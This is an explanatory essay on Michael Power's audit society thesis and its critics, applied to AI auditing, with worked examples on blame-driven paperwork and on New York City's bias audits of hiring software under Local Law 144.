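# Michael Power's audit society thesis and the auditing of AI

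## What Michael Power argued about auditing

An audit is a check of an organisation's claims or systems against stated criteria, reported to someone other than the checker. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an outside accountant examines a company's books and tells the shareholders whether they can rely on them. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in the 1990s that Britain had started to audit almost everything else, including hospitals and schools, and that a good deal of this checking produced reassurance without making anything safer or better. He called such checks "rituals of verification". His argument is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) too. New York City has since made audits compulsory for some hiring software, the European Union has done the same for the largest online platforms, and some AI developers let outsiders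 test their models.

Power first made the case in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos. His book *The Audit Society* followed in 1997, with a paperback in 1999. Italian, Japanese and French translations came out within a decade. LSE credits Power as the first to identify the trend. Jeremy Lonsdale, a director at the National Audit Office, which audits British central government, said that several ideas from the book "shaped the agenda".

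### Why Britain began to audit everything

By 1994 Power could point to audits of medical care, data, patents, companies' effects on the environment, and whether public bodies gave value for money, and he thought there were many more. Auditing had begun to grow in the early 1980s, in both Britain and North America. He traced this growth to three overlapping developments: new public management, louder demands for accountability, and quality assurance.

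*‘The Audit Society’ in action* (Cumming, 2014), a doctoral study of audit in the Scottish health service, uses "new public management" to describe how governments adopted management techniques to run public services, most visibly in Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Sweden. Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain handed decisions down to public bodies, but ministers did not want to lose control of them. Auditing seemed to allow both, since local managers could make decisions while central government read the auditors' reports.

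The demands for accountability came from taxpayers who wanted to know what their money bought, and from charities, pressure groups and trade unions concerned with how companies affected workers and the environment. Power drew on agency theory, an economic account of what happens when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) and cannot watch the work. The principal distrusts the agent, so the agent gains by bringing in a third party to vouch for him. Once officials think of a hospital this way, they see the public as the principal and the doctors as agents who are not fully trusted.

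Quality assurance came from manufacturing. Under the British standard BS 5750, a certifier checked whether a factory had written down its procedures for making good products and whether it followed them, not whether the products were any good. A school can write down procedures as easily as a factory can, which is probably why the idea spread so easily beyond manufacturing.

### Checking the checks

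A hospital that has to shorten its waits illustrates the loop of objectives, measures, monitoring and reporting. It sets an objective, such as treating patients within eighteen weeks of referral, and measures its performance by the percentage of patients treated in that time. To monitor this, clerks enter dates and a data office calculates the percentage. The hospital then reports the percentage to its board and to the ministry, and the board adjusts the objective for the next year, which starts the loop again.

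The hospital's auditor mostly checks that the objective is in writing, that the measure has a definition, that the clerks' entries add up to the published figure and that a manager signed the report. She could also sit in the clinic or telephone patients, but she rarely does either. Power calls this the "control of control", because she audits the hospital's system for monitoring itself and relies on that system to oversee the treatment of patients.

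Auditors have decent reasons to check an organisation's controls and records instead of its work directly. A large organisation does too many things for anyone to check them all, and an accountant isn't qualified to judge a hip operation but can judge a set of records. A hospital with bad records very likely has other problems too. But a hospital can also carefully track and manage a number that doesn't measure its care well. The auditor's clean report is then accurate about the hospital's controls, and newspaper readers take it as a statement about the care.

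Before any of this can happen, somebody has to turn the hospital's work into something an auditor can check. Power calls this property auditability, and his most precise description of how it is produced is in a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). The article begins with what he calls primary traces, the small standard records that staff make as they work, such as a date, a tick or a code. A trace has to leave out most of the event, because only simple, uniform records can be added together. The data office then combines the traces into an account of performance (91% within eighteen weeks, for example), and the ministry may combine the accounts of all its hospitals into a league table. The auditor follows this path, called the audit trail, backwards from the published 91% to the department totals and then to single entries, and she can verify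 the figure if the records agree at every step.

An audit trail covers only what someone recorded, so a man who had his operation in week seventeen and a serious infection in week nineteen counts as a success. The recorded traces are also less solid than they look because, Power argues, a trace re-describes an event for some purpose. For example, a clerk might enter "patient unavailable", which stops the eighteen-week clock. The patient may have gone on holiday, or the hospital may have offered her a date that it knew she could not make. The entry is the same in both cases, and both pass the audit. A hospital can therefore become thoroughly auditable without becoming more answerable to its patients.

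### Comfort, badges and the regress

Part of Power's explanation for why people accept such checks starts from what auditing textbooks call the expectations gap. The public expects a financial audit to catch fraud or warn of a collapse, but auditors promise much less. Power thought this gap was useful to almost everyone with a say in the matter, though most writers treat it as an embarrassment for the profession. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can point to a high level of assurance that they have not had to supply. In the hospital's case, the board and the minister want a clean report, and the auditor wants to be rehired next year. A critical report makes trouble for all of them and leaves some with a share of the blame, a danger that Power's later work calls secondary risk.

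Outsiders also find it hard to tell a good audit from a poor one. If the hospital has a year without scandal, the audit may have worked, there may have been nothing to find, or there may have been many problems that nobody looked for. Power wrote that the success or failure of an audit never becomes a public fact. When a scandal breaks, people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing.

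Power argued that an organisation gains legitimacy by submitting to an audit, regardless of what the auditor does. A hospital can print "independently audited" in its annual report, and very few readers will ask what the auditor examined.

Auditing also raises the question of who checks the auditor. If the ministry does not trust the clerks, it can ask the data office to check them, then internal auditors to check the data office, then an outside firm to check the internal auditors. Each layer examines the records of the layer below, and each could be wrong. Power observed in 2019 that auditors now have to produce traces of their own work so that somebody can audit them. Nothing in the procedure determines where the checking ends, so people stop when they decide to trust somebody.

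Cumming studied a real case like this in Scotland, where staff at NHS Lothian, a regional health board, were alleged to have manipulated waiting times. The board published an internal investigation. A waiting-time group at the board then produced a report, the accountancy firm PwC reviewed the lists, and Audit Scotland, which audits Scottish public services, carried out a national review. Cumming reads the episode as evidence for Power, because the Scottish government used the appeal of audit to restore confidence in waiting-time figures across the whole health service. But it is also evidence against him, because by her account the publication of the PwC report turned a local issue into a national crisis, and a ritual that produced only comfort would not have done that.

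### Decoupling and colonisation

Power described two ways for an audit to go wrong, and they are close to opposites.

In decoupling, the audit runs alongside the real work without changing it. A hospital might appoint a compliance officer to keep tidy files and deal with the auditors, while the surgeons book patients exactly as before. The hospital pays the officer's salary, and the files may create false confidence.

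In colonisation, the audit's measures change the work itself, often for the worse. Surgeons start to choose patients by how close they are to week eighteen, so a man with a minor hernia in week seventeen goes ahead of a woman in week six whose condition is getting worse. This happens because everyone takes the audit seriously. The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright describe a milder version in their own profession. In CaMP Anthropology's *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), they recall that attending to whatever managers measured pulled them away from teaching, research and the care of students. They also recall that schools, universities and charities across Britain were building up paper trails at the time to give auditors something to inspect.

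The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A decoupled audit needs stronger enforcement, so that somebody has to act on the result. Stronger enforcement of a colonising audit makes the damage worse, so that kind of audit needs a better measure or no measure at all.

The thesis is also hard to test, because a follower of Power can call it decoupling if audited surgeons carry on as before and colonisation if they change what they do. Some result has to count against the thesis. The obvious candidate is an audit that finds a real hazard and leads the organisation to fix it without damaging something else. Power never denied that such audits exist, but he wrote much less about them.

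### The critics

The most persistent complaint about Power's work is that it gives "audit" no fixed meaning. In their critical but friendly review, *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) questioned his definition of audit, his idea of auditability and his account of the causes. They also saw more room than he did for auditing to do some good. Maltby (2007) was harsher in *There is no such thing as audit society*. She pointed out that Power declines to define auditing near the start of his 1994 text because he thinks what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. She wrote that this allows anything called an audit to serve as evidence, including a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles.

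Power's refusal was deliberate, and it suits the study of why so many organisations want to call what they do an audit, since that requires looking at how the word spread. It does not help to establish whether a given audit works. Maltby noted that some British standards help buyers to tell safe electrical goods from ones that will electrocute them. A theory that groups such a standard with a university's research assessment overlooks a difference between them. Power's 2019 article partly addresses this problem, since medical and financial audits do share a trail of traces and totals. But it also widens the category, because he counts customers' ratings on travel websites as traces too.

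For *In Search of the Audit Society*, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) interviewed auditors, inspectors and the people they examined in health care, the police and schools. They concluded that Britain had a "performance measurement society", in which auditing was one part alongside inspection and self-assessment, and that the audit part was more of a mess than a system. They also doubted that public-sector audits were as visible to the public, or as useful to services, as people supposed. Power has more or less accepted this criticism. In 2019 he wrote about "performance accounting and auditing" together, and acknowledged that the phrase "audit society" refers only "imprecisely" to the growth of performance measurement in public management. The criticism changes little for the hospital, where the clerk fills in the same form whether an auditor, an inspector or a ministry statistician will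 read it, but it weakens the historical claim that auditing in particular took over the public sector.

A more serious criticism concerns the selection of cases. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by the political scientist Christopher Hood and colleagues. They found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically, and they called the thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that the cases were picked because they show the result to be explained. For example, someone who studies only hospitals where targets distorted treatment will find that targets distort treatment. Maltby could also quote Power in 2003 urging researchers to concentrate on evidence of negative consequences, which is a clear example of this fault.

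Power has no good defence here and eventually stopped offering one. The flaw is in his method, though, and the thesis could still be true. A fair test would set the same questions in advance for every audit, and would include audits without selecting them for their failures. It would ask what the auditor checks, against which criteria, who does the checking, what follows from a bad result, and how the organisation uses a good one.

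The accounting scholar David Hatherly objected that audits can restore trust, whereas Power had mostly written about them as symptoms of distrust. Maltby's history supports Hatherly, at least in places. In the mid-nineteenth-century cotton companies of Oldham, each shareholder had one vote, some shareholders served as amateur auditors, and local newspapers printed the accounts. Small investors relied heavily on those audits. By the end of the century, bigger investors had bought out the small ones, changed the rule to one vote per share, and come to prefer inside knowledge to auditing. The small investors had wanted an effective audit and for a time had one, and Maltby complains that Power leaves such people out of his account, in which the public is anxious and easy to fool.

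Power's 1994 text partly answers Hatherly by arguing that trust in an audit society moves from the people who do the work to the people who check it. A patient who no longer believes the surgeon may believe the auditor. Whether that is an improvement depends on the auditor's ability to find a problem and willingness to report it. The auditors in Oldham had their own money in the company, which gave them a stronger reason to look for problems than a hospital's auditor, who usually has a contract with the hospital or its funder.

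Maltby's last criticism was about motive. In 2003, Power portrayed the person under audit as a senior professional with long training and a growing row of filing cabinets, who wonders why nobody trusts her as an expert any more. Maltby heard in this the "fury at being made accountable" of the educated middle class. Her criticism of the tone is fair, and patients and pupils rarely get to speak in this literature. But it proves less than she wanted, because a surgeon who resents a target may still be right about what it does to her patients.

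### What Power conceded, and the audit-trail model

In "The Audit Society: Second Thoughts" (2000), Power called for research into what auditing does to the people under audit, including how they game the measures. He was in effect admitting that the book had claimed more than its evidence supported. Three years later he still described that evidence as growing but inconclusive. His fullest concession came in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), which took up three weaknesses that critics had found: the argument was too centred on Britain, it sampled on the dependent variable, and it gave no mechanism by which the effects of auditing persist.

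Audits multiply even though everyone in the hospital complains about them. If they are as bad as their critics believe, this is a puzzle, and the mechanism that would explain it is missing. Theories about the prestige of transparency explain why a ministry introduces an audit, but not why hospital staff then extend it without any order from above.

In 2019, Power proposed a model with two forces. Push is the resistance people feel to a crude record of their work, and pull is the attraction of seeing that work turned into a fact that others recognise. To illustrate pull, he asked academic readers to consider how they feel about their own citation counts. Each time people produce the records, the pull grows a little and the push weakens.

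Power's example is a university researcher. A chief executive emails to say that her published work helped him change how his company runs. She is pleased and thinks no more about it. Then her university has to report on the "impact" of its research outside the academy, and her dean asks her to build a case study around the email. In the first stage, she complies but thinks the exercise is crude. In the second, outside assessors give her case study the top score, the dean congratulates her, colleagues begin to ask her advice, and her criticism softens into suggestions for doing it better. By the third stage, she is seeking such emails without anyone forcing her, and she edits and files them in case an inspector asks. She will also carry the habit into whatever the university measures next.

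Power named four conditions that should speed this up or slow it down.

- **Fit with existing work.** An airline pilot does not resent the pre-flight checklist, which pilots helped to design and which is useful in the cockpit. A record that exists only for the auditor meets more resistance, and may tempt people to tick the box without doing the job.
- **Habits outside work.** People who spend their evenings rating restaurants and comparing schools are likely to object less when someone rates them.
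- **Blame.** Where staff expect censure they document more than the rules ask. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds the American Sarbanes-Oxley law required companies to report on their internal controls, and companies and their advisers produced records far in excess of the formal requirement.
- **The standing of specialists.** A compliance department with a large budget and the ear of the board will spread its methods. A diversity officer who runs one half-day course a year will not.

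The hospital scores high on at least two of these, since a missed target can end a manager's career and the data office reports directly to the board. Cumming found something similar at the national level. The Scottish performance regime gave Audit Scotland no formal role in assessing the health service, but Audit Scotland created one for itself, moving from traditional external auditor to authoritative commentator on the service's performance.

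The model is a theory with one illustration, which Power calls "not entirely fictional", and he offers its four conditions as hypotheses for others to test. He also doubted his own strongest version, in which people stop criticising the records altogether. The model gives a plausible answer to the third weakness on his 2024 list, but it doesn't answer the first two, because it shows that the mechanism could operate anywhere, not how often it does. Power also found it hard to imagine a workplace where all four conditions pointed away from more auditing, which could make the model hard to test.

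In a large change from his work in the 1990s, Power's 2019 article no longer treats auditing as harmful by nature. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Philip Selznick, that a value has no effect in an organisation until somebody builds it into a routine, but that the routine always puts the value at risk. Before there was a target, the hospital may have had no idea how long its patients waited. The eighteen-week figure is crude, and surgeons can game it, but because of it the board has to discuss waiting times. In Power's account, companies made a box-ticking exercise of Sarbanes-Oxley, but over time internal controls still gained a public visibility that they had lacked. Auditing can therefore "crowd in" a value as well as crowd it out. On this version of the thesis, whether auditing does harm depends on the particular audit, which leaves room for Power's own proposals for doing it better.

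Power was less sure how far any of this applies to digital technology. With enough data, a firm can relate any record to any other, and the orderly process of building totals from traces may stop mattering. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), a self-critical look back, he wrote that the thesis needs adjusting for "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting data on people's behaviour for profit, because the lines between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring.

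### Terms for the auditing of AI

AI auditing has its own terms, which the hospital example can also illustrate. Suppose the hospital buys an AI system that reads referral letters and ranks patients by urgency.

In a third-party audit, a body other than the developer or the hospital checks the system against stated criteria and reports on it. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it ranks older patients too low. An evaluation can be part of an audit, but a developer can also run one without telling anyone.

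Conformity assessment is the European Union's procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. Depending on the product, the maker may do this alone or need an outside body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In a safety case for the referral system, the developer would have to explain why it is safe in this kind of hospital, with these patients, and with a nurse looking over its rankings.

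A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The referral system might well run on one. The hospital's auditor would then be checking a product whose most important part came from another company. That company would have tested the model for other purposes and decided how much of the results to publish.

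## Managing blame instead of danger, and how to recognise it in an audit

Everyone involved with the hospital's referral system has to worry that it might harm a patient, which Power calls the primary risk, and that they might be blamed for the harm, which he calls the secondary risk. He drew this distinction in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), a lecture to chartered accountants in London that he expanded into a book for Demos.

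Power started with the accountants' term "audit risk", an idea from the 1980s that originally meant the chance that a client's accounts were seriously wrong and the auditor missed it. Auditors divided it into risks in the client's business, such as weak controls, and risks in the audit, such as an unlucky sample of invoices. Over time they also came to include the risk that they themselves would lose money or reputation.

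Power thought this made sense for any single firm, but he worried about the profession as a whole, because the state gives accountants a monopoly on audits so that somebody will look for bad accounts on everyone else's behalf. He saw insurers, governments and other professions making the same shift and putting more of their effort into protecting themselves.

### Brent Spar and Andersen

Power dated the boom in risk management to 1995, the year Barings bank collapsed and Shell tried to dispose of Brent Spar, an old oil installation, in the North Sea. According to calculations at the time, disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm. Campaigners organised against Shell anyway, drivers boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money. Power attributed this to Shell's failure to communicate the calculations to the public. Other managers could instead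 have concluded that choosing the least harmful option doesn't protect a company from blame.

The accounting firm Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. Power described a "multiplier" effect, in which markets took the actions of a few employees as a sign of the whole firm's culture. The surviving firms became much more careful about which clients they accepted and kept. Turning away a dubious client protects the auditor but not the client's shareholders, who presumably end up with a less selective auditor.

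Accountants normally ignore errors too small to matter, but newspaper coverage of even a minor fine can ruin a reputation, so a firm worried about its reputation can't safely ignore anything. In *Risky business*, a short article from the same year, Power called the result an "endless quest for knowing the unknowable". Outside evaluators add to the risk. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) argued that bodies that rank English universities create reputational risk for them, and that universities change their practices in response.

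### Defensive wording and the retreat of judgement

Power predicted that auditors' reports would become standardised, with defensive, uninformative wording. He compared them to references for students, which had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to investigate applicants instead.

An auditor of the referral system might suspect that it ranks older patients too low. She could report that suspicion, or she could write that she "noted no exceptions in the procedures performed" and add a disclaimer that the procedures did not cover clinical outcomes. The second wording is true and hard to sue over, but the hospital would not learn from it that older patients may be ranked too low.

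Power thought society had an implicit bargain with its experts, who get exclusive rights to certain work and in return make risky judgements that may look wrong later. If people punish every judgement that turns out badly, experts fall back on procedures they can defend. *Is risk management dangerous?*, David Rowe's response in the trade press, quotes Power's book on "strategies that displace valuable – but vulnerable – professional judgement in favour of defendable process".

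Rowe's own example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. He recalls that companies spent far more on testing and certification than people close to the systems thought useful, because a large bill would be the best defence if something failed. This is one practitioner's recollection with hindsight, but he rightly compares these companies with areas that had not taken the bug seriously, which he says had no major problems either.

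### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can come to prefer paperwork to safety. Suppose the developer of the referral system estimates a 2% chance that the system will seriously harm a patient this year. If that happens, people will blame the developer 90% of the time. The developer's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8% of what the blame would cost in lawsuits and lost contracts.

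The developer can pay for mitigation that halves the chance of harm, such as having a nurse reread the letters the system ranks lowest. It can instead pay for an audit of its procedures and a file of signed risk assessments. This paperwork does not change the system, but it cuts the chance of blame after a harm to 30%.

| Choice | Chance of harm | Chance of blame after a harm | Expected loss, as a share of the cost of blame |
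| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Mitigation | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Paperwork | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Both | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

A developer that cares only about blame will choose the paperwork, even though it leaves the patients' risk at 2%. Across a thousand such hospitals, this choice leads to about twenty harms instead of ten, but the developer is blamed for six instead of nine.

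The developer chooses the paperwork because it cuts blame by two-thirds, while mitigation cuts harm by only half. Changing the 2%, or how bad blame is for the developer, wouldn't change that choice. If the paperwork left the chance of blame above 45%, the developer would choose mitigation.

Several other assumptions matter too:

- The two measures cost the same. Paperwork is probably cheaper in practice, which would strengthen the result.
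- The developer buys only one of them. This matters less than it seems, because once the paperwork is in place, mitigation saves the developer only 0.3% of the cost of blame, compared with 0.9% before. Even a firm that could afford both has lost most of its reason to make the system safer.
- Blame costs the same with or without paperwork. If a journalist shows that the paperwork was hollow, the blame may be worse. Mitigation wins if the paperwork makes blame more than one and a half times as costly.
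- The developer loses nothing from the harm itself. If a court made it pay compensation for every harm, regardless of blame, mitigation would win once the compensation exceeded 30% of the cost of blame. A conscience would have the same effect.

The example's biggest assumption is that the audit finds nothing useful. An auditor who found the fault and got the developer to fix it would also lower the chance of harm. So the example shows why a firm might want an audit that finds nothing useful, but it isn't evidence that audits are generally like this.

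It also exposes a difficulty with Power's remedy. He wanted the public to accept that reasonable judgements sometimes turn out wrong, and to blame people less for honest failures. Less blame would weaken the case for defensive paperwork, but also the developer's selfish case for mitigation. His remedy therefore relies on professionals who want to prevent harm for its own sake.

### When protecting a reputation also prevents harm

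Power raised the objection to his own argument that some organisations have few assets besides their reputation, so losing it is their primary risk and managing it is completely rational. He replied that individuals inside the organisation still face serious personal consequences if they are blamed, and will act defensively.

I think that reply is true but misses a simpler one.

The developer's primary risk may be losing its reputation, but the patient's is still being harmed. The two risks coincide only if harm to patients also damages the developer's reputation, which depends on what outsiders can see.

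Researchers without inside access can sometimes see enough to measure a failure. For the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender, using them as a customer would. They found the systems much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that several facial recognition tools worked better for Black women after the study. Because the researchers had measured and published the failure itself, the obvious way for a company to restore its reputation was to fix the product.

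Hartmann and colleagues also describe Wirecard, a German company whose outside auditors checked it several times without revealing that its business was a fraud. Until investigative journalists exposed the fraud, a clean audit protected Wirecard's reputation but not its investors. Brent Spar is a different failure, because the public could see Shell's plan but, if the calculations were right, misjudged the harm. Protecting its reputation would therefore have pushed Shell towards a more harmful option.

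The referral system looks closer to Wirecard than to Gender Shades. A patient who waits too long may never learn that software ranked her letter, and her doctors may attribute the outcome to the disease. If people traced only one harm in ten to the developer, mitigation would save it just 0.1% of the cost of blame, so the developer would have little selfish reason to pay for either the nurse or the paperwork.

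### What AI scholars have made of Power

Writers on AI auditing cite Power for opposite purposes. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, accepts that financial audits are rituals whose main function is to produce comfort, and sees some promise in this. He argues that nobody can remove every risk from an AI system, but that audits can promote trust between parties with competing interests because the procedure is regular and transparent.

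This argument has some merit, because if an auditor runs the same tests on the referral system every year, the hospital and the developer at least have common results to argue about. But the same tests can be wrong every time, and if the system is dangerous, trusting it increases the danger. Mökander warns elsewhere in the article that safety audits can become box-ticking exercises that create a false sense of security.

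*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable" and adopts auditability as a design goal, to be reached through documentation, traceable data and access to logs. That is reasonable, since nobody can investigate a bad ranking if the system kept no record of it. Power's warning applies when people then treat good records as evidence that the rankings are good.

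Other scholars are more worried about audit washing, the use of a weak audit to make an inadequate system look credible. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as a way for powerful interests to create the impression of accountability. Hartmann and colleagues think internal audits are especially prone to it, because a company can pick the fairness measure that makes its product look good. They also cite Power's view that an audit becomes "ceremonial" when the organisation's own control structures influence what outsiders examine.

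Outside auditors may not solve the problem. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that traditional audit firms could standardise the work until the more ambitious research methods disappear. Strong supporters of outside audits share some of this concern. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have deep access to AI companies' confidential information, but they also list the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges.

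### Five signs of drift

The five signs below are meant to help tell a useful audit from a ritual. They are an interpretation of Power's work, put together for comparing AI audits. Power gave no such checklist himself, and he might not accept all of them. The opposite of each sign would count against his thesis.

| Question | Sign of drift | Evidence against drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the auditor check? | The organisation's controls, and not the hazard | Tests of the hazard itself, in conditions close to real use |
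| By which criteria? | Criteria chosen because they are easy to check | Criteria with a known link to harm, even where testing them is expensive |
| Who does the checking? | An auditor who depends on the audited organisation, or who protects herself | An auditor who can afford to report bad news, and has done so |
| What follows an adverse finding? | Nothing | A repair, a limit on use or a penalty that would not otherwise have happened |
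| How do people use the result? | They offer the fact of an audit as proof of safety | They rely on what the auditor found, including the limits |

A study of DNA software shows the signs in practice. American forensic laboratories use this software to compare a crime-scene sample, often a mixture of several people's DNA, with a suspect's profile. Each laboratory has to validate the software before using it on real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treated these validations as audits and compared five public reports with ASB 018, a national standard for such work. It found that all five could pass as compliant while falling short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

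The question of what the auditor checks comes from Power's "control of control". In 2004 he observed that societies keep turning dangers into problems of organisational control. One of his examples was Harold Shipman, a doctor whose murders of his patients led Britain to change how it registers and monitors doctors. Such controls can reduce danger, as good building regulations, another of his examples, do by keeping people alive in earthquakes. They become a problem when nobody tests whether they work. In New York, one laboratory's software wrongly indicated that people's DNA was not in a sample when it was. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and run the software again, but it never tested whether analysts do.

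Power argues that a defensible process tends to displace judgement, and one result is that auditors choose convenient criteria. For example, only two of the five audits used test samples built specifically to examine mixtures of relatives' DNA, although these mixtures are common in casework and more likely to produce false matches. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes a similar pressure on AI rules. Limited resources push assessors to test a model's behaviour when they cannot directly verify the claims made about it, and once regulators accept this substitute, later rules are likely to keep it.

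Power worried about auditors who manage their own risk, but dependence on the audited organisation can have the same result. The Colorado laboratory's report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer had submitted the summary and data files. In AI research, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of AI systems work together and found that most had no external, independent auditor. However, more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so the review is weak evidence about working practice.

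Adverse findings should have consequences. ASB 018 was meant to make laboratories limit their use of the software based on the failures they found. Jin and colleagues found that in all five audits the laboratories avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits. Academic audits of AI also often have little effect. *AI auditing* (2024) found that many had less impact than audits by journalists, civil society, governments and industry, and that an audit's impact depended heavily on the auditor's relationships with the company and the people affected.

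The last sign is the use of an audit as a badge. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court counted a DNA program's compliance with published standards in favour of admitting its results.

The study has limits. It covers only five reports, and Jin and colleagues expect about a hundred to exist. Three of the five predate the standard, and only one includes a claim of compliance. The researchers also read the requirements as permissively as they could, to find out what the standard allows. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software.

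### What would count against the thesis

There is also contrary evidence from the same field. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the prosecution's DNA results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own validations. *Can AI be Accountable?* cites a case from outside the courtroom, in which Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

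Power's 2004 lecture includes a forecast that is awkward for his own argument. He had heard that the American securities regulator expected auditors to qualify a fifth of their opinions under the new Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls. Auditors who existed only to reassure would not do that. But it would still matter whether the companies then fixed their controls.

An audit with no visible consequences may still have reduced harm. A developer that knows an auditor is coming may repair the referral system the week before, so the auditor finds nothing and changes nothing. Comparing harm at audited organisations with harm at similar unaudited ones can reveal this effect. If the audited group does better because of the audits, without new damage elsewhere, the thesis fails for those audits, even if their reports are full of disclaimers.

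## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good first case for the five signs because it was the first law anywhere to require independent audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have since read nearly every audit they could find. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

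Employers use hiring software largely because they receive so many applications. In a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. Software can score or rank that many people cheaply. But it can also rank women or Black applicants lower than equally good candidates, and a rejected applicant has almost no way to tell that this happened.

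### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar statistics to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. So the law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview and work history 30% each, but not to one that weights all three equally.

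The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. A covered employer must get an independent audit of the tool every year and post a summary on its careers page. It must also notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

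Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that it does not require employers to do anything in particular about a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It would therefore not have tested for the problem in the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) first case over hiring software, settled in 2023, in which the software had automatically rejected older applicants.

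The duties fall on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, mostly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone. The city keeps no register of audits.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The auditor's main job is to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60.

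Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory effect and a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 uses the regulators' formula but leaves out their threshold. The city's own sample audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", reports a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women without comment. The sample has only twelve Asian women, three of whom scored well, and the ratio would have doubled if three more of them had.

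For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a large disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.0, but the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 of whom are men. Then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews. The ratio of those rates is 0.25, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

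### How pooling can hide a bad result

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. For example, the auditor could add the data from the employer with the ratio of 0.60 to data from others that together selected 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one employer | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
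| The other employers | 360 of 900 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 1.00 |
| All together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 384 of 1,000 (38.4%) | 0.96 |

The employer can post the 0.96 ratio. Even a smaller pool that added just 100 men and 100 women, selected at equal rates, would raise the employer's ratio to 0.80.

DCWP's rule lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it gave the auditor its own past data for the pool or has never used the tool before. The employer in the example meets the first condition. An employer with enough data of its own may still rely on a pooled audit, and one of the rule's examples is an employer with three years of sufficient data. The other employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. The published summary must explain where the data came from, but the rule does not require a separate ratio for each employer.

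Pooling employers' data helps because a small firm may have too few applicants for a stable ratio, and a larger sample gives a better estimate of how the tool behaves in general. But employers set their own cut-off scores, so the pooled ratio may not tell a rejected applicant what she wants to know about the employer she applied to.

Pooling can also make a fair employer appear biased. Suppose one firm selects half of its 80 male and 20 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 20 male and 80 female applicants. Each firm has a ratio of 1.0. Together they select 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.43, only because more women applied to the more selective firm.

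### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, the way a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

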